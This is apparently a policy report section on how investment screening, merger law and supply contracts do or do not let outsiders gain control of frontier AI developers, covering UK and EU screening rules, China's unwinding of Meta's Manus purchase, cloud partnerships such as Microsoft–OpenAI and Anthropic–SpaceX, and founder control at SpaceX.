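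### The golden share in US Steel

In one recent case, CFIUS review left the US government with lasting power inside US Steel, which Nippon Steel of Japan had agreed to buy for $14.9 billion. President Biden prohibited the purchase in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review, then allowed the deal in June on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement and give the government a "golden share", a single share with special powers and no claim on profits.

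US Steel's charter requires it to get the government's written consent before moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh, changing its name, transferring production or jobs abroad, cutting its promised investment of about $11 billion, or closing certain plants. The government can also appoint a director. While Trump is president, the charter gives the power of consent to him by name, or to someone he chooses. After that, the power passes to the Treasury and Commerce Departments.

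In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the chief executive that Trump would use the golden share to block the plan, and the company reversed its decision.

Many of these rights protect jobs and investment and are only loosely related to national security. Nippon Steel accepted them because it would otherwise have lost the deal. Skydance faced the same pressure at the FCC.

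A golden share in an AI developer could be useful if it only blocked the transfer of model weights abroad or the sale of the company to a hostile state. If the share carried broader consent rights, a president could use it to decide which models the developer released, whom it served and which safety rules it dropped. A review meant to prevent capture by a foreign state would then have helped one person at home gain control of the developer. Any law that permits such shares should therefore list the decisions they cover and give the vote to an office rather than a named individual.

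### American buyers

CFIUS has power only over foreign investors. Mondaq's *Treasury Advances CFIUS Known Investor Program And Requests Public Input* (2026) notes that American bidders don't have to file, which gives them an advantage over foreign ones in an auction. The committee does not judge an American buyer's honesty, competence or plans, even if the company for sale could build dangerous models.

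Foreign funding does not necessarily bring an American buyer's purchase before CFIUS. If a US citizen borrowed $50 billion from a foreign state's bank to buy control of an AI developer, the committee could step in only if the lender also gained rights over the developer. The borrower would have a strong incentive to keep such rights out of the written contract.

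## How do Britain and the European Union screen purchases of AI companies?

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force since January 2022, lets a minister block anyone's purchase of a company on national security grounds. Even a British citizen may need the government's permission before buying a British AI company, whereas CFIUS has no power over American buyers. In the European Union, each of the 27 countries runs its own screening system and decides for itself, but from January 2028 all of them will have to review foreign investments in developers of the most powerful AI models before the investments go ahead.

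### When a buyer must notify the British government

The British Act requires prior approval for large purchases of shares in companies in 17 sensitive areas, including AI. A buyer must notify the government before its shares or votes pass 25, 50 or 75 percent, according to Gregson and Ryan's *Foreign Direct Investment (FDI) And National Security Screening*. An investor that goes from 20 to 26 percent must notify the government, but can then generally go up to 50 percent without notifying it again. A stake the size of Microsoft's 27 percent of OpenAI would cross the first threshold, but the Gulf funds' stakes of a few percent would not.

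The UK government defines AI broadly, as technology that lets a device or software perceive its environment through data, interpret the data in a way that approximates cognitive abilities, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions. But under its *National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* regulations (2021), a company that works on AI falls within the mandatory rules only if its work is for identifying or tracking objects, people or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security.

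A developer that sold only a writing assistant might not qualify. OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly would if they did their cyber security work in Britain, because the Act covers foreign companies that carry out a listed activity there. As with the American test based on customers' data, a frontier developer would come under review because of only one part of its business.

The UK government has promised to change this definition to leave out most companies that only use AI and concentrate on those that create or modify AI systems, according to its response to a public consultation, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). Some respondents asked for a threshold based on computing power, but the government's list of next steps does not include one. The government had not put the new definition before Parliament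 by early September 2026, according to Mondaq's *The National Security And Investment Act 2021*.

Gregson and Ryan report that British buyers accounted for 65 percent of the deals screened in the year to March 2025. A British billionaire who tried to buy Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would probably have to file. Google did not have to when it bought DeepMind in 2014, eight years before the Act came into force.

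This is still not a fit-and-proper test, because officials consider the buyer's record and ties only to judge the risk to national security. A reckless or dishonest buyer could pass if the minister saw no such risk. Decisions are also hard to predict because the Act does not define national security. *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, warns that it is uncertain which capabilities the government will decide Britain must control.

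### Smaller stakes, code and late reviews

The government can also call in deals that nobody has to notify. It can review a smaller stake that gives its holder material influence over the company's policy, the same low standard that Britain's merger authority applied to Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI.

The British government can also call in purchases of assets for review, including source code, algorithms and designs. Model weights would presumably count, so the minister could stop a developer from licensing a copy of its model to a foreign company, even if no shares changed hands. But officials have to find out about the licence themselves, perhaps after the developer has already sent the files.

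Once the government accepts a notice, it has 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in for further review. That review has a limit of 30 working days, which the government can extend by 45, and extend again if the buyer agrees. Requests for information pause these deadlines. The harder cases take about 110 working days from filing to decision, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

If nobody notified the government of a deal, the minister can call it in within six months of learning about it, and normally no later than five years after completion. The five-year limit does not apply if the buyer was required to notify.

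A buyer who completes a notifiable purchase without approval commits a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The government can also fine a company up to £10 million or 5 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The purchase is void, so in British law the buyer never acquired the shares. This is a stronger sanction than an order to sell, because the buyer has no valid votes in the meantime. The effect is less clear for shares in an American developer with a London office, since a court in Delaware might still treat the buyer as their owner.

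Buyers can ask the government to validate a void purchase. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) counts 42 such requests in the latest year, against 1,135 mandatory notices and 147 voluntary ones. Some buyers apparently overlook or misread the rules.

### How often Britain intervenes

The table shows what the government did between April 2025 and March 2026. The figures come from its annual report, as summarised by the law firms Clifford Chance, Bristows, Travers Smith (*NSI Act Annual Report 2026*, 2026) and Dechert (*Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report*, 2026).

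| Stage or outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Notices received | 1,324 |
| Notified deals reviewed | 1,220 |
| Notified deals called in | 54 |
| Other deals called in | 6 |
| Cleared after a call-in | 44 |
| Allowed on conditions | 8 |
| Blocked | 1 |
| Withdrawn after a call-in | 4 |

The outcomes do not add up to the 60 call-ins, presumably because some reviews continue into the next year. Defence accounted for 58 percent of the notices. Investors linked to China were involved in about a third of the call-ins and final orders, according to Mondaq, but made only a small share of the notices.

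In Britain, fewer than one in a hundred reviewed deals ended in conditions or a ban. CFIUS intervenes in a much larger share of its full notices, but Britain requires notices from many domestic buyers who pose no obvious risk. The British conditions would often be appropriate for an AI developer. Katten, another law firm, lists conditions such as information security controls and limits on transferring intellectual property or data.

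### A camera chip and a chip factory

The first deal that Britain blocked under the Act was a technology licence rather than a purchase of shares. The University of Manchester had agreed to license a design for an image sensor to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, a Chinese company. The sensor processes images inside the chip, which helps robots and drones to react quickly. The government prohibited the licence in July 2022. In a short public notice, it explained that the technology had both civilian and military uses, and that the buyer could use it to build capabilities that might threaten national security. It did not disclose what evidence it had about the company.

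The government has also undone a purchase that was more than a year old. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese parent, raised its stake in a semiconductor factory in Newport, Wales, from 14 to 100 percent in July 2021. The Act was not yet in force, but it would let ministers review deals completed since November 2020. In November 2022 the government ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 percent. It feared that Nexperia might bring advanced chip work back to the site, and that the location could give the company access to expertise at neighbouring firms. Nexperia sold the factory to Vishay, an American company, in 2024.

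The Manchester ban came before any transfer of technology, whereas the Newport order left Nexperia's engineers with whatever they had learned at the factory.

### The European Union's first attempt

The EU's first screening law, from 2019, let member countries exchange information and warnings about foreign purchases but did not require them to screen any. Fourteen countries had no screening system when the law took effect that April, according to Mondaq. A buyer who expected trouble in one country could start in another. By April 2026 all 27 countries had a system, according to the law firm Weil, though the systems differed in what they covered and when buyers had to wait for approval.

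Germany's decision on Elmos shows how much depends on the national government. Elmos, a German chipmaker, agreed in December 2021 to sell its Dortmund factory for about €85 million to Silex, a Swedish company with a Chinese owner. After roughly ten months of review, the economics ministry sent the companies a draft approval, but the cabinet prohibited the sale in November 2022. The government said the purchase would have endangered public order and security, and that conditions on the sale would not have removed the danger. It gave few details, citing business secrets, so outsiders could not tell what had changed since the draft.

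Silex was an EU company, and the 2019 law generally covered only direct investments from outside the Union. German law still covered this case because it took Silex's Chinese owner into account. The EU's new law requires every member country to do the same.

### The revised EU rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) replaces the 2019 law. It entered into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it applies only from 17 January 2028, and the old law and the national systems continue until then. Some countries are moving sooner. The Netherlands will require notice when someone buys significant influence in an AI company from 1 January 2027, according to Jones Day's *Dutch FDI Screening Expands To Six New Technologies On January 1, 2027* (2026).

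Under the new regulation, foreign investors will need prior approval to invest in an EU company that researches or develops either of two kinds of AI:

- general-purpose models, or systems based on them, that are suitable for space or defence uses
- general-purpose models with systemic risk, or systems based on them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

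The second item fits frontier developers much better than the British list of purposes does, because it depends on the model itself. It would cover a European developer such as Mistral, in France, if the company's models were powerful enough. It would cover a purchase of OpenAI or Anthropic in the United States only if the purchase gave the buyer influence over a European subsidiary that did such work.

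The regulation has no percentage threshold, though countries may add one. It covers investments that let a foreigner take an effective part in managing or controlling the company, but not purely financial investments. According to the preamble, this influence can come from shares, contracts, board seats or a supplier's leverage.

The table compares the British rules with the EU minimum for a local developer of a very powerful model. It assumes the developer also does cyber security work, which brings it within the current British definition.

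| Transaction | Britain today | EU minimum from January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| A citizen buys 60% in his own name | Needs approval | Not covered |
| A Gulf state fund buys 3% and gets no other rights | No notice; call-in only if it gains material influence | Not covered |
| A US cloud supplier buys 15% and gets significant board representation | No notice, but call-in is possible | Needs approval if it gains an effective part in management |
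| A foreign company licenses the model weights but buys no shares | No notice, but call-in is possible | Not covered |

The EU approach is better at catching influential minority investors in advance, and the British approach is better at covering domestic buyers and sales of technology. Individual EU countries may go beyond the EU minimum. A law for AI developers could combine the two approaches.

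Each country must complete its first review within 45 days of a filing and can then open a deeper investigation, for which the regulation sets no maximum length. If a buyer fails to file, the country must be able to review the investment for at least two years after completion. The regulation requires officials to consider whether a buyer has opaque ownership, has broken the law, or is likely to pursue a foreign state's goals. Its definition of a beneficial owner includes anyone on whose behalf someone else invests, so it covers nominee arrangements like BCCI's.

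### How far the Commission can push

The European Commission, the EU's executive, cannot block a purchase or force a country to block one. Suppose a fund controlled by a foreign government wanted a large stake in a French developer of a systemic-risk model. France would have to tell the Commission and the other EU countries within 15 days of the filing. If the Commission thought, for example, that the purchase threatened security in more than one country, it could issue an opinion and propose conditions, normally within 30 days of France's notice.

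France would have to give the opinion "due consideration" and attend a meeting if the Commission asked for one. It could still approve the fund. Within seven days of its decision taking effect, it would have to explain any disagreement to the Commission and to the countries that had commented. This would put some pressure on a government that wants foreign money, but the public would not see the explanation.

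The Commission can also issue an opinion on several investments taken together. This would be useful if one fund bought stakes in competing AI developers, as MGX has done in the United States, though each stake would still have to give the fund some influence over the developer.

The Commission has more power over a country that intervenes too much, because EU law protects the free movement of capital. In 2025 Italy used its screening law to put conditions on a bid by one Italian bank, UniCredit, for another, Banco BPM. UniCredit withdrew the bid, and the Commission later opened legal proceedings against Italy over the law. A country that used security screening to steer its AI developers towards favoured domestic owners could face a similar challenge, though the challenge would probably come after the buyer had given up.

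### How China undid Meta's purchase of Manus

China has gone further than Britain or Germany by undoing an American company's purchase of Manus, an AI company based in Singapore. Manus makes an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it made Manus a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought Manus that December for more than $2 billion.

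Chinese officials soon began investigating whether the sale had broken rules on export controls and technology transfer. On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, ordered the companies to undo the sale. *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (Small, 2026) describes the order as a brief statement and attributes it to fears that valuable technology would leak to a rival country. Meta maintained that the purchase complied fully with the law, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

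Meta complied anyway. By June it had cut its operational and data-sharing links with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). On 11 August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again and would delete the data that some users had generated since Meta took over. The state newspaper China Daily, in *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), called this a rare unwinding of a major cross-border technology deal.

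The case shows that a government can stop a foreign buyer even after an AI company has moved abroad and the sale has closed. But Meta had owned Manus for almost four months before the order, and Meta's engineers would have kept whatever they had learned about the product. The preamble to the new EU regulation cites this kind of irreversible access as a reason for requiring prior approval.

China issued the order to keep technology away from an American competitor, and the company's own managers had wanted the sale. The order is therefore not a model for protecting an AI company from capture. A government uses this kind of review power to protect whatever it values, which may differ from the purposes in a developer's charter.

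### What outsiders can learn

The British government does not have to publish anything about a deal unless it makes a final order, which bans the deal or imposes conditions on it. It must then publish a notice of the order (UK government, 2022). These notices usually name the parties and give the reasons in a few sentences. In the latest year, the government therefore published notices of nine decisions and left more than a thousand clearances unpublished.

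If MGX bought 30 percent of a British AI developer and the minister cleared the purchase, nobody would have to announce the review. Outsiders could usually still discover the purchase, because private British companies must disclose on a public register who holds more than 25 percent of them. But outsiders would not know what the minister had asked or what MGX had promised informally.

The new EU regulation requires each country to publish yearly totals by outcome, sector and investor nationality, without identifying individual deals. Officials will have more detail from a shared database, due by July 2027, which will record the buyer, the target and the result of each case notified to the other countries, including withdrawals. A country could then see that a buyer had already failed to win approval in another.

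Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a file could expose intelligence sources or the target's technology. But it also prevents voters from telling whether a minister cleared a buyer on the evidence or as a favour. Courts provide a partial check. Buyers can challenge a British order, and the EU regulation guarantees them a judicial remedy, whereas US law exempts the president's decision from review. However, judges defer heavily to ministers on national security. In 2024 the High Court in London upheld an order that made LetterOne, an investment company founded by Russian businessmen, sell a British broadband provider.

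Nobody is likely to bring such a case against a clearance, because the buyer is satisfied and the public may not know that a review took place. After deciding whether to allow a buyer to take a stake in an AI developer, a government could publish the buyer's name, the size of the stake and any conditions, and keep only the intelligence secret.

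## Can a company be controlled through computing power and contracts instead of shares?

Most of the reviews described so far begin when someone buys shares. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent data centres from SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's competitor xAI. This was a contract for a service, so investment screeners had no share purchase to examine. But it left a competitor able to take away computing power that Anthropic badly needed.

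### Why a supplier can put pressure on a developer

A frontier developer needs huge numbers of specialised chips to train its models and answer its users. It usually rents them from a cloud provider, and few providers can supply enough. In late 2023, some developers waited months for chips on the main clouds, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission.

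Suppose a developer gets 60 percent of its computing from one provider and would need a year to replace it. The provider asks the developer not to sell its models through a competing cloud. If the developer refuses and the provider cuts it off, the developer loses a year of growth, which is probably worth more than the sales it would give up by agreeing, so it agrees even though the provider has no votes. The provider may not even need to threaten a cutoff, since both sides can do the same calculation. The provider has less leverage if it would also lose heavily from a cutoff, or if the contract forbids one.

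Moving to another cloud provider can be slow. OpenAI announced in July 2019 that it would move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later, in December 2020. Software written for one type of chip may also need rewriting for another. When the FTC staff wrote their report, Amazon and Google offered the AI chips they design only through their own clouds, so a developer that relied on those chips could not have changed providers without also changing chips.

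### What the cloud providers received

The FTC staff examined three partnerships, using confidential documents that the companies had to hand over. The table gives the publicly reported sums as of January 2025.

| Partnership | Invested in the developer | Developer's commitment to spend on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment that came with the second half of the investment |
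| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it. FTC staff call this circular spending. A provider that gets its money back this way has largely invested computing instead of cash, and the developer can't spend that money on a competing cloud. The provider also takes less risk than an ordinary investor. One provider noted internally that if its partner ran out of money, the provider could resell the computing capacity or use it.

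The staff concealed which company had agreed to most of the other terms. At least one partnership included each of these:

- The developer could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud.
- The provider received advance notice of important decisions.
- The provider could see confidential financial and customer data, in one case including weekly revenue trends.
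- The provider had access to the outputs of the developer's models and planned to train its own models on them.
- Engineers from one company worked inside the other, an arrangement that one company called "the primary vehicle" for transferring technology.

The first two terms give the provider influence over the developer's decisions, or at least a chance to object. The others give the provider access to the developer's knowledge, which may make influence unnecessary. In November 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared the next day, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to continue the work alone. A company that wants a powerful model for its own purposes may also be able to license it without controlling the developer. A law that vetted only owners would not cover these arrangements.

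Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carried no votes, according to press reports cited by the FTC staff, so counting votes would not have revealed much either.

FTC staff did not assess whether any of the terms broke the law, and the study has had no obvious follow-up. The law firm Troutman (2025) called the study's significance uncertain because the FTC's priorities appeared to be shifting under President Trump.

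### Britain's decision on Microsoft and OpenAI

Britain's merger authority, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), asked whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. British merger law recognises three levels of control. A company has material influence if it can significantly affect another company's commercial policy, for example through a veto. It has de facto control if it can determine that policy, and legal control if it owns a controlling interest. The CMA can review a deal that takes a company to any of these levels, or from one level to a higher one.

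The CMA opened its investigation in December 2023, weeks after OpenAI's board had fired Sam Altman and then taken him back with Microsoft's support. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since its first investment in 2019. OpenAI initially denied this, but later gave the CMA examples of how Microsoft used its leverage. The CMA therefore had to decide whether Microsoft had moved from material influence to de facto control.

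Much of the evidence suggested that Microsoft had a very strong position. It was OpenAI's largest investor and for years its only supplier of computing. It had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, with some exceptions, including artificial general intelligence. OpenAI also had to host its models and services on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, which made it harder to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023, OpenAI consulted Microsoft about a collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. The CMA removed many details from the published decision at the companies' request, so outsiders can't judge how hard Microsoft pushed.

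Microsoft had few formal powers, however. It could not appoint a director, and its vetoes were mostly the usual protections for a financial investor. The CMA relied on several recent signs that OpenAI could act against Microsoft's interests:

- In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from a group of investors that included Thrive Capital, and obtained a $4.4 billion credit line from banks.
- Its nonprofit board grew from four members in December 2023 to ten in January 2025, most of them independent. Microsoft gave up its observer's seat in July 2024.
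- In January 2025 Microsoft stopped being the exclusive supplier of new computing capacity. It kept a right of first refusal, meaning that OpenAI had to offer it the business first, and it remained the only supplier for the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models.
- Microsoft also let OpenAI build capacity elsewhere, which allowed it to pursue Stargate, a data centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and MGX.

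On 5 March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but could not determine its commercial policy. The CMA gave particular weight to OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft for computing. Because Microsoft had not moved from material influence to a higher level of control, the CMA had no power to review the partnership, and it never ruled on whether the partnership harmed competition.

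The computing contract changed six weeks before the decision, after more than a year of investigation. The companies may have loosened their ties just enough to escape review, but OpenAI also needed far more computing than before, which was a good reason to want other suppliers. Whatever the motive, OpenAI became less dependent without an order from the CMA.

The other obstacle was that the CMA generally has four months to refer a completed deal for an in-depth investigation. In 2019 it saw no reason to examine Microsoft's investment, because OpenAI was not yet selling anything in Britain. When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, the CMA decided that Microsoft's level of influence had probably not changed. By the time OpenAI was important enough to worry about, the CMA could no longer review the influence Microsoft had acquired in 2019. A law for AI developers should let the regulator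 review an existing relationship once a developer becomes powerful, because the most important contracts may date from when the developer was small.

### From contract to shares

The October 2025 restructuring replaced some of Microsoft's contractual power over OpenAI with ownership. Microsoft received its 27 percent stake and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, argues that OpenAI's dependence "never resolved into independence" and that each new version of the partnership stayed below the threshold for control.

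That seems too pessimistic about computing power, since OpenAI could now sign with another supplier without first offering Microsoft the business. She is right that Microsoft kept a great deal of influence, but more of it now comes from a stake that ownership law can measure. That 27 percent stake would exceed the fixed threshold in US banking law, but the figure assumes that investors convert all their rights into shares, so Microsoft's share of the votes may differ.

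### Other reviews and the Brazilian exception

Competition authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed eight deals between AI developers and large technology companies since late 2023, by Vaithyanathan's count. Most ended the same way as the OpenAI case. The table lists the outcomes she describes.

| Authority | Deal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Microsoft–OpenAI, Microsoft–Mistral and Amazon–Anthropic | Outside merger law |
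| Britain | Microsoft–Inflection | Reviewed and cleared |
| Germany | Microsoft–OpenAI | Outside merger law |
| European Union | Microsoft–Inflection | Referral closed |
| Brazil | Nvidia–Run:ai, Microsoft–Mistral and Google–Character.AI | Outside merger law |
| Brazil | Microsoft–Inflection | Merger review ordered |

In the Mistral case, the CMA said it would judge such partnerships by looking at computing commitments, distribution agreements and plans for future collaboration, then asking whether the developer depends on its partner so heavily that the partner can influence its commercial policy. This test is sensible, and a partner could in principle meet it without owning any shares. Weil, a law firm, notes that the CMA accepted that Microsoft did not have material influence over Mistral.

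In 2024, Microsoft acquired some of the assets of Inflection, a chatbot developer, and hired several of its staff, including its chief executive, who took over Microsoft's consumer AI business. Brazil's competition authority called in the deal under Article 88(7) of the country's competition law, which lets it review deals that are too small for mandatory notification. It reasoned that the arrangement amounted to an acquisition. The same power would help against a buyer who takes a developer's staff and technology but not its shares. The case is a weaker precedent for supply contracts, because a cloud provider that rents out computing power doesn't absorb its customer's business.

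### Anthropic's contract with SpaceX

SpaceX disclosed its contract with Anthropic on 20 May 2026, in the papers for its stock market listing. Under the main terms, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower payments in the first two months, and either side could end the contract on 90 days' notice. The payments would total nearly $45 billion over three years (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). The contract covered capacity at two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. SpaceX was also training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2.

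Elon Musk held 85.1 percent of SpaceX's votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*, so he could decide whether the company kept supplying Anthropic with computing power. A week after the disclosure, he wrote that SpaceX had committed to only 180 days, at its own request, and that if computing became very scarce "we might need it back at some point". NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026) reports that he also promised Anthropic a reasonable way out.

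Anthropic apparently accepted such terms because new capacity from Amazon and Google was not arriving fast enough, according to The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk clarifies SpaceX’s Colossus AI lease with Anthropic* (2026). The company raised its customers' usage limits as soon as it had the deal.

SpaceX had ordinary commercial reasons to sign too. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to link Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of communication delays and mismatched chips. Its AI division also needed the money, having made an operating loss of almost $2.5 billion on revenue of about $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's payments at the full rate come to $3.75 billion a quarter, so a cutoff would also hurt SpaceX unless it could quickly find another tenant or a better use for the chips.

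The companies have since changed the terms. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic's listing papers, filed in October, show payments rising to about $3.1 billion a month under two agreements. Neither side can give notice on the first before January 2027, or on the second before March. SpaceX therefore can't withdraw until about April 2027, but by then Anthropic may depend on SpaceX more than it did in May 2026.

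There is no public sign that Musk has used the contract to influence Anthropic. If he did, rules modeled on the Federal Reserve's limits on business dealings would not apply, because those limits cover only suppliers with at least 5 percent of the votes.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a programming tool that lets users choose between models from several developers. In April 2026 its owner, Anysphere, agreed to combine the product with SpaceX's computing power. The agreement gave SpaceX a choice between buying Cursor for $60 billion and paying a $10 billion break-up fee, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. SpaceX chose to buy in June and completed the purchase in August. The computing partnership became full ownership in about four months, which is a good reason to count options from the day a company grants them, as the Federal Reserve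 does.

OpenAI's contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of control. On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. Cursor would receive no new models in the meantime. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that OpenAI could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms. OpenAI claimed that after Musk bought Twitter, the company broke its contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

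OpenAI was in effect vetting Cursor's new owner. It looked at Musk's record and refused to deal with him, much as a bank regulator might reject a buyer with a history of breaking rules. But OpenAI was not impartial, since it had been fighting Musk in court and sells its own coding tool, Codex, which stands to gain from the cutoff. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) describes the decision as turning access to models into a competitive weapon.

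The threat was fairly weak in this case. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models served about 5 percent of user traffic and that the companies were discussing a solution. Users could keep using the models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts or another cloud, according to the International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Anthropic offered more computing power for its own models in Cursor. A small company whose product ran on a single model would have been in much more trouble.

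A similar clause in an AI developer's computing contracts could discourage a hostile takeover, because the bidder would risk buying a company that had lost access to its data centres. It would also give the cloud provider a say in who may own the developer, which is a lot of power for a company that may itself want to buy the developer.

### Should heavy dependence count as control?

Vaithyanathan argues for a wider legal test that would let regulators act on accumulated dependence. They could then step in before a developer was locked into one supplier, and before that supplier had learned the plans of a company it also competes with. Under the present rules, a few firms can acquire influence over most frontier developers without crossing the threshold for control. She also mentions structural proposals, such as barring cloud providers from developing foundation models and chip designers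 from investing in AI developers.

She concedes that a test broad enough to catch this kind of influence would also catch ordinary investment. The problem is even worse for supply contracts. Almost every frontier developer depends on chips made by TSMC in Taiwan and could not replace them for years. TSMC has no evident say in what any developer trains or releases, but a test based on dependence alone would treat it as controlling them all. Regulators using such a test would have to vet many suppliers, and some suppliers might refuse to serve AI developers to avoid being vetted.

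Another reply is that developers now spread their purchases. Anthropic plans to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over ten years, divided among SpaceX, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters' account of the listing papers. The SpaceX contract is worth up to $84.5 billion, at most about 16 percent of the total. Anthropic could probably survive losing that share of its computing, and its other suppliers would want to sell it a replacement.

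This reply is fairly convincing for the largest developers, though less so when chips are scarce, because a developer can't quickly replace even a small supplier if the others have no spare capacity. All four of Anthropic's suppliers also develop their own models, so switching between them wouldn't end its dependence on competitors.

A supplier's share of spending is therefore a poor measure of its power. A better measure would be the notice it must give compared with the time the developer would need to replace it. SpaceX's original contract required 90 days' notice, while OpenAI's move to Azure apparently took at least 17 months. That move was not an emergency, so the comparison exaggerates the difference, but a developer facing several months without enough computing power would still find it hard to refuse its supplier a favour.

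Even then, the supplier should probably count as a controller only if it also has some say over the developer's decisions, such as a veto over new products or a right to approve partners. This test would exclude TSMC and most ordinary suppliers, but would have covered Microsoft's position at OpenAI before 2025. If a developer depends on a supplier without such rights, requiring the supplier to give longer notice before cutting it off would address the danger more directly than reviewing the supplier's character. The rule would need an exception for suppliers that cut off a customer to stop serious misuse, and someone other than the supplier would have to check that this was the real reason.

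## Why does ownership review miss founders and insiders?

Founders and insiders, like suppliers, can have power over an AI developer without buying its shares. Bank regulators and CFIUS review changes of control, and a founder who keeps control never causes one. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, for example, so there was no purchase for a regulator to approve. An approved owner can also become much more powerful without buying anything more, as Google did when DeepMind grew from a research start-up into a frontier developer. An executive with no shares may run a company because its staff are loyal to him and he decides who can use its unreleased models.

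### Inheritance and buybacks

Some laws do treat a change as a new event even if the holder did nothing, as US banking law does with heirs. FCC (2014) rules give the new holder of a wireless licence 30 days to file when the licence passes involuntarily, such as when the previous holder dies.

A share buyback can also give an existing holder control. If a founder owns 24 million of a bank's 100 million voting shares and the bank buys back 5 million shares from other people, his stake rises from 24 to 25.3 percent, which is above the 25 percent threshold. The Federal Reserve's rules give him 90 days after he learns of the buyback to file a notice. The FCC's *Assignment of authorization or transfer of control, notification of consummation* (2019) treats any move from below 50 percent ownership to 50 percent or more as a transfer of control, which would seem to include a buyback that lifts a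 founder from 49 to 51 percent.

These rules are worth copying, but they would have little effect on the people who control AI developers now. A founder who already has 60 percent of the votes crosses no threshold when a buyback gives him 62 percent. He would face review only if the law required it for everyone already in control when it took effect, and US banking law exempted existing owners in 1979.

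### SpaceX and xAI

Musk has twice merged xAI with another of his companies. In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network formerly known as Twitter, and paid in shares. In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, also for shares. Musk controlled all three businesses before and after the deals, so a change-in-control rule would not have triggered a review. But the deals combined a frontier AI developer, a social network, a rocket company that works for the US military and an internet service with more than 10 million users in a single company.

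SpaceX's plan for its stock market listing kept Musk in control of the company. Class A shares have one vote each and Class B shares have ten. In May 2026, Musk held 12.3 percent of Class A and 93.6 percent of Class B, according to investingLive (2026), which gave him 85.1 percent of the votes. These figures imply that he owned about half of all Class A and Class B shares. Fortune (2026) reported that an amended prospectus in June projected he would have roughly 82.4 percent of the votes after the offering.

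Musk could sell most of his stake and still choose a majority of SpaceX's board. The Council of Institutional Investors, or CII (2026), which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected that Class B holders would elect 51 percent of the directors for as long as a single Class B share existed. SpaceX's amended prospectus, the *S-1/A*, confirms that Musk controls those seats while he has most of the Class B votes.

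Other shareholders can't easily take Musk to court either. Texas law lets SpaceX, a Texas company, block lawsuits from shareholders who together hold less than 3 percent of its stock, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 3 percent stake is worth $45 billion. At Tesla, a shareholder with nine shares once persuaded a court to cancel Musk's pay package, though Musk won it back on appeal.

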